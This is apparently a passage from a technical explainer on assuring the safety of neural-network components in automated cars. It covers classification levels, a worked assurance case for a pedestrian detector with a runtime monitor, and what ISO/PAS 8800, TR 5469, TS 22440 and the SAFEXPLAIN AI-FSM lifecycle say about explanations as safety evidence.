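A learned monitor fits level A2 if it only provides a diagnosis. If its alarm makes the car brake, an assessor might reasonably treat it as A1. According to the document, the evaluation can change with how critical the diagnosis is. A saliency score that runs in the car has the same level as the monitor that uses it. If developers use the same saliency method only to find weaknesses before release, it belongs to level B2.

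The technology classes describe how well engineers can check the component. Class I covers technology that they can develop and review under existing functional-safety standards. In Class II, those standards are not sufficient, but additional methods can provide the missing evidence. In Class III, no known methods are sufficient. Parts of the same component can belong to different classes. For example, the library that runs a network's calculations may be in Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be in Class II or III.

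A pedestrian detector might reach Class II if its makers can state the properties it needs, such as a maximum miss rate in daylight, and have methods to show that it has them. If they can't, it is in Class III, and the document gives no suitable way to use it at any level from A1 to C. An autoencoder monitor must be classified by the same test because it is also a neural network, but engineers can develop a simple brightness check as Class I. The code that computes a saliency map could also be in Class I, since it follows fixed formulas, but correct code does not guarantee that the map predicts errors.

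The scheme is an example in a technical report, not a set of requirements. However, it clearly restricts continued learning during operation to level D.

### An assurance case for the pedestrian

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks a main claim into smaller ones, supports each with evidence and states the assumptions. Salvi and colleagues' study of operating conditions includes one for a scenario with a stopped car ahead.

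For the example car, the main claim could be: "When the car is driving in daylight at no more than 50 km/h and a pedestrian is in the lane 20 m ahead, the car hits the pedestrian in at most 1.1 of 10,000 encounters." This rate would be far too dangerous for a real car, but it keeps the numbers small.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| The car uses the system only in the conditions covered by the tests | Tests of the speed, light and map checks | The light sensor may not notice glare |
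| The network loses a pedestrian for several frames in at most 1 of 1,000 encounters | 3,000 independent encounters without such a loss | The encounters took place in only two cities |
| The monitor confirms an alarm within three frames in at least 90% of such losses | 29 provoked losses, all with an alarm in time | Provoked losses may be easier to recognise |
| After such an alarm, the car stops in time in at least 99% of cases | 300 successful braking tests with worst-case computing delays | The road was dry |
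| The car brakes needlessly at most once in 100 hours | 300 hours without needless braking | There was little traffic close behind |

The network loses the pedestrian in 10 of 10,000 encounters, and the monitor misses one of these. In the other nine, braking fails 1% of the time, which adds about 0.1 expected collisions. The total is about 1.1 collisions per 10,000 encounters.

Each of the three rates has a 5% chance of being worse than its test suggests, so confidence in the main claim is only about 85%. To reach 95%, the engineers would need about 4,100 encounters, 39 losses and 410 braking tests.

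The weakest part is the claim about the monitor. If most losses on the road happen in low sun, and low sun also impairs the monitor, its catch rate in those conditions could be 40% instead of 90%. The collision rate would then rise to about 6 in 10,000. The assessor should ask for tests on losses from each known cause, with a separate result for low sun, instead of one average.

An explanation could support this case in two ways. If the saliency score is part of the monitor, it contributes to the alarms in the third row. Developers could also use saliency maps to argue that the network responds to people and not to bus shelters, which would be a reason to expect similar results in a third city. If they do, the assessor should ask for tests of whether the maps are faithful.

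### What the standards contain

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, is the most relevant document for the example car. ISO published the first edition in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which it can issue sooner than a full standard. Engineers use it with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes how they derive safety requirements for the vehicle and then assign the relevant ones to the AI system.

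One clause covers assurance arguments, including the categories of evidence and the roles of numerical targets and qualitative arguments. Another covers safety during operation, including technical safety measures, data collection on the road, regular re-evaluation of the assurance argument, and new approval after retraining. The assurance case above would therefore have to change if data from cars on the road showed losses that the tests had not included.

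Priyadershi et al. (2026), in *Output Type Before Quality*, examined ISO/PAS 8800 and three other safety publications for passages that call for explanations. They report that Annex D of ISO/PAS 8800 treats explainability as a safety-related property and lists two analysis techniques, counterfactual analysis and causal Bayesian networks, which model how causes lead to effects. A counterfactual question for the example car is whether the detector would have found the pedestrian without the glare. They acknowledge that turning such passages into tests for explanation methods requires interpretation, because the standards describe results and do not prescribe methods.

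Sources disagree about which standards cover explainability. A table in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska et al., 2026) lists it as covered by ISO/IEC TR 5469 but not by ISO/PAS 8800. The table also dates ISO/PAS 8800 to 2022, two years too early, so the clause-by-clause reading by Priyadershi et al. is probably more reliable.

ISO/IEC TS 22440 covers similar ground to TR 5469 but adds requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project description from the German standards body, Part 1 contains requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions around AI, and for AI used in development. Engineers are to use it with existing functional-safety standards. Part 2 provides guidance and Part 3 examples. Voting and comments on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project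 page for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. The stated scope of Part 1 includes methods, techniques and architectures, but does not specifically mention explanations as evidence.

AI-FSM, short for AI functional safety management, is a development lifecycle from the SAFEXPLAIN project, not an international standard. It keeps the conventional steps from hazard analysis to the final test and adds steps for the learned component. Developers specify and check the data, train and test the model, and then adapt it to the machine's computer. They repeat the test because adapting the model, for example by converting it to less precise numbers, can change both the network's errors and the monitor's scores. Explanations can help by revealing a weakness in the data or the model, but developers still have to test whether their fix has removed it.

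None of these frameworks justifies accepting a saliency map alone as proof of safety. ISO/PAS 8800 comes closest to giving explanations a formal role, and TR 5469 treats them as an aid to verification and audits. An explanation is most convincing when it leads to a test with a measurable result. If saliency maps suggest that the detector relies on bus shelters, engineers can remove the shelters from 1,000 images and count how many pedestrians the detector still finds. If detection falls from 98% to 80%, the drop is evidence of a weakness, whether or not the assessor trusts the map.
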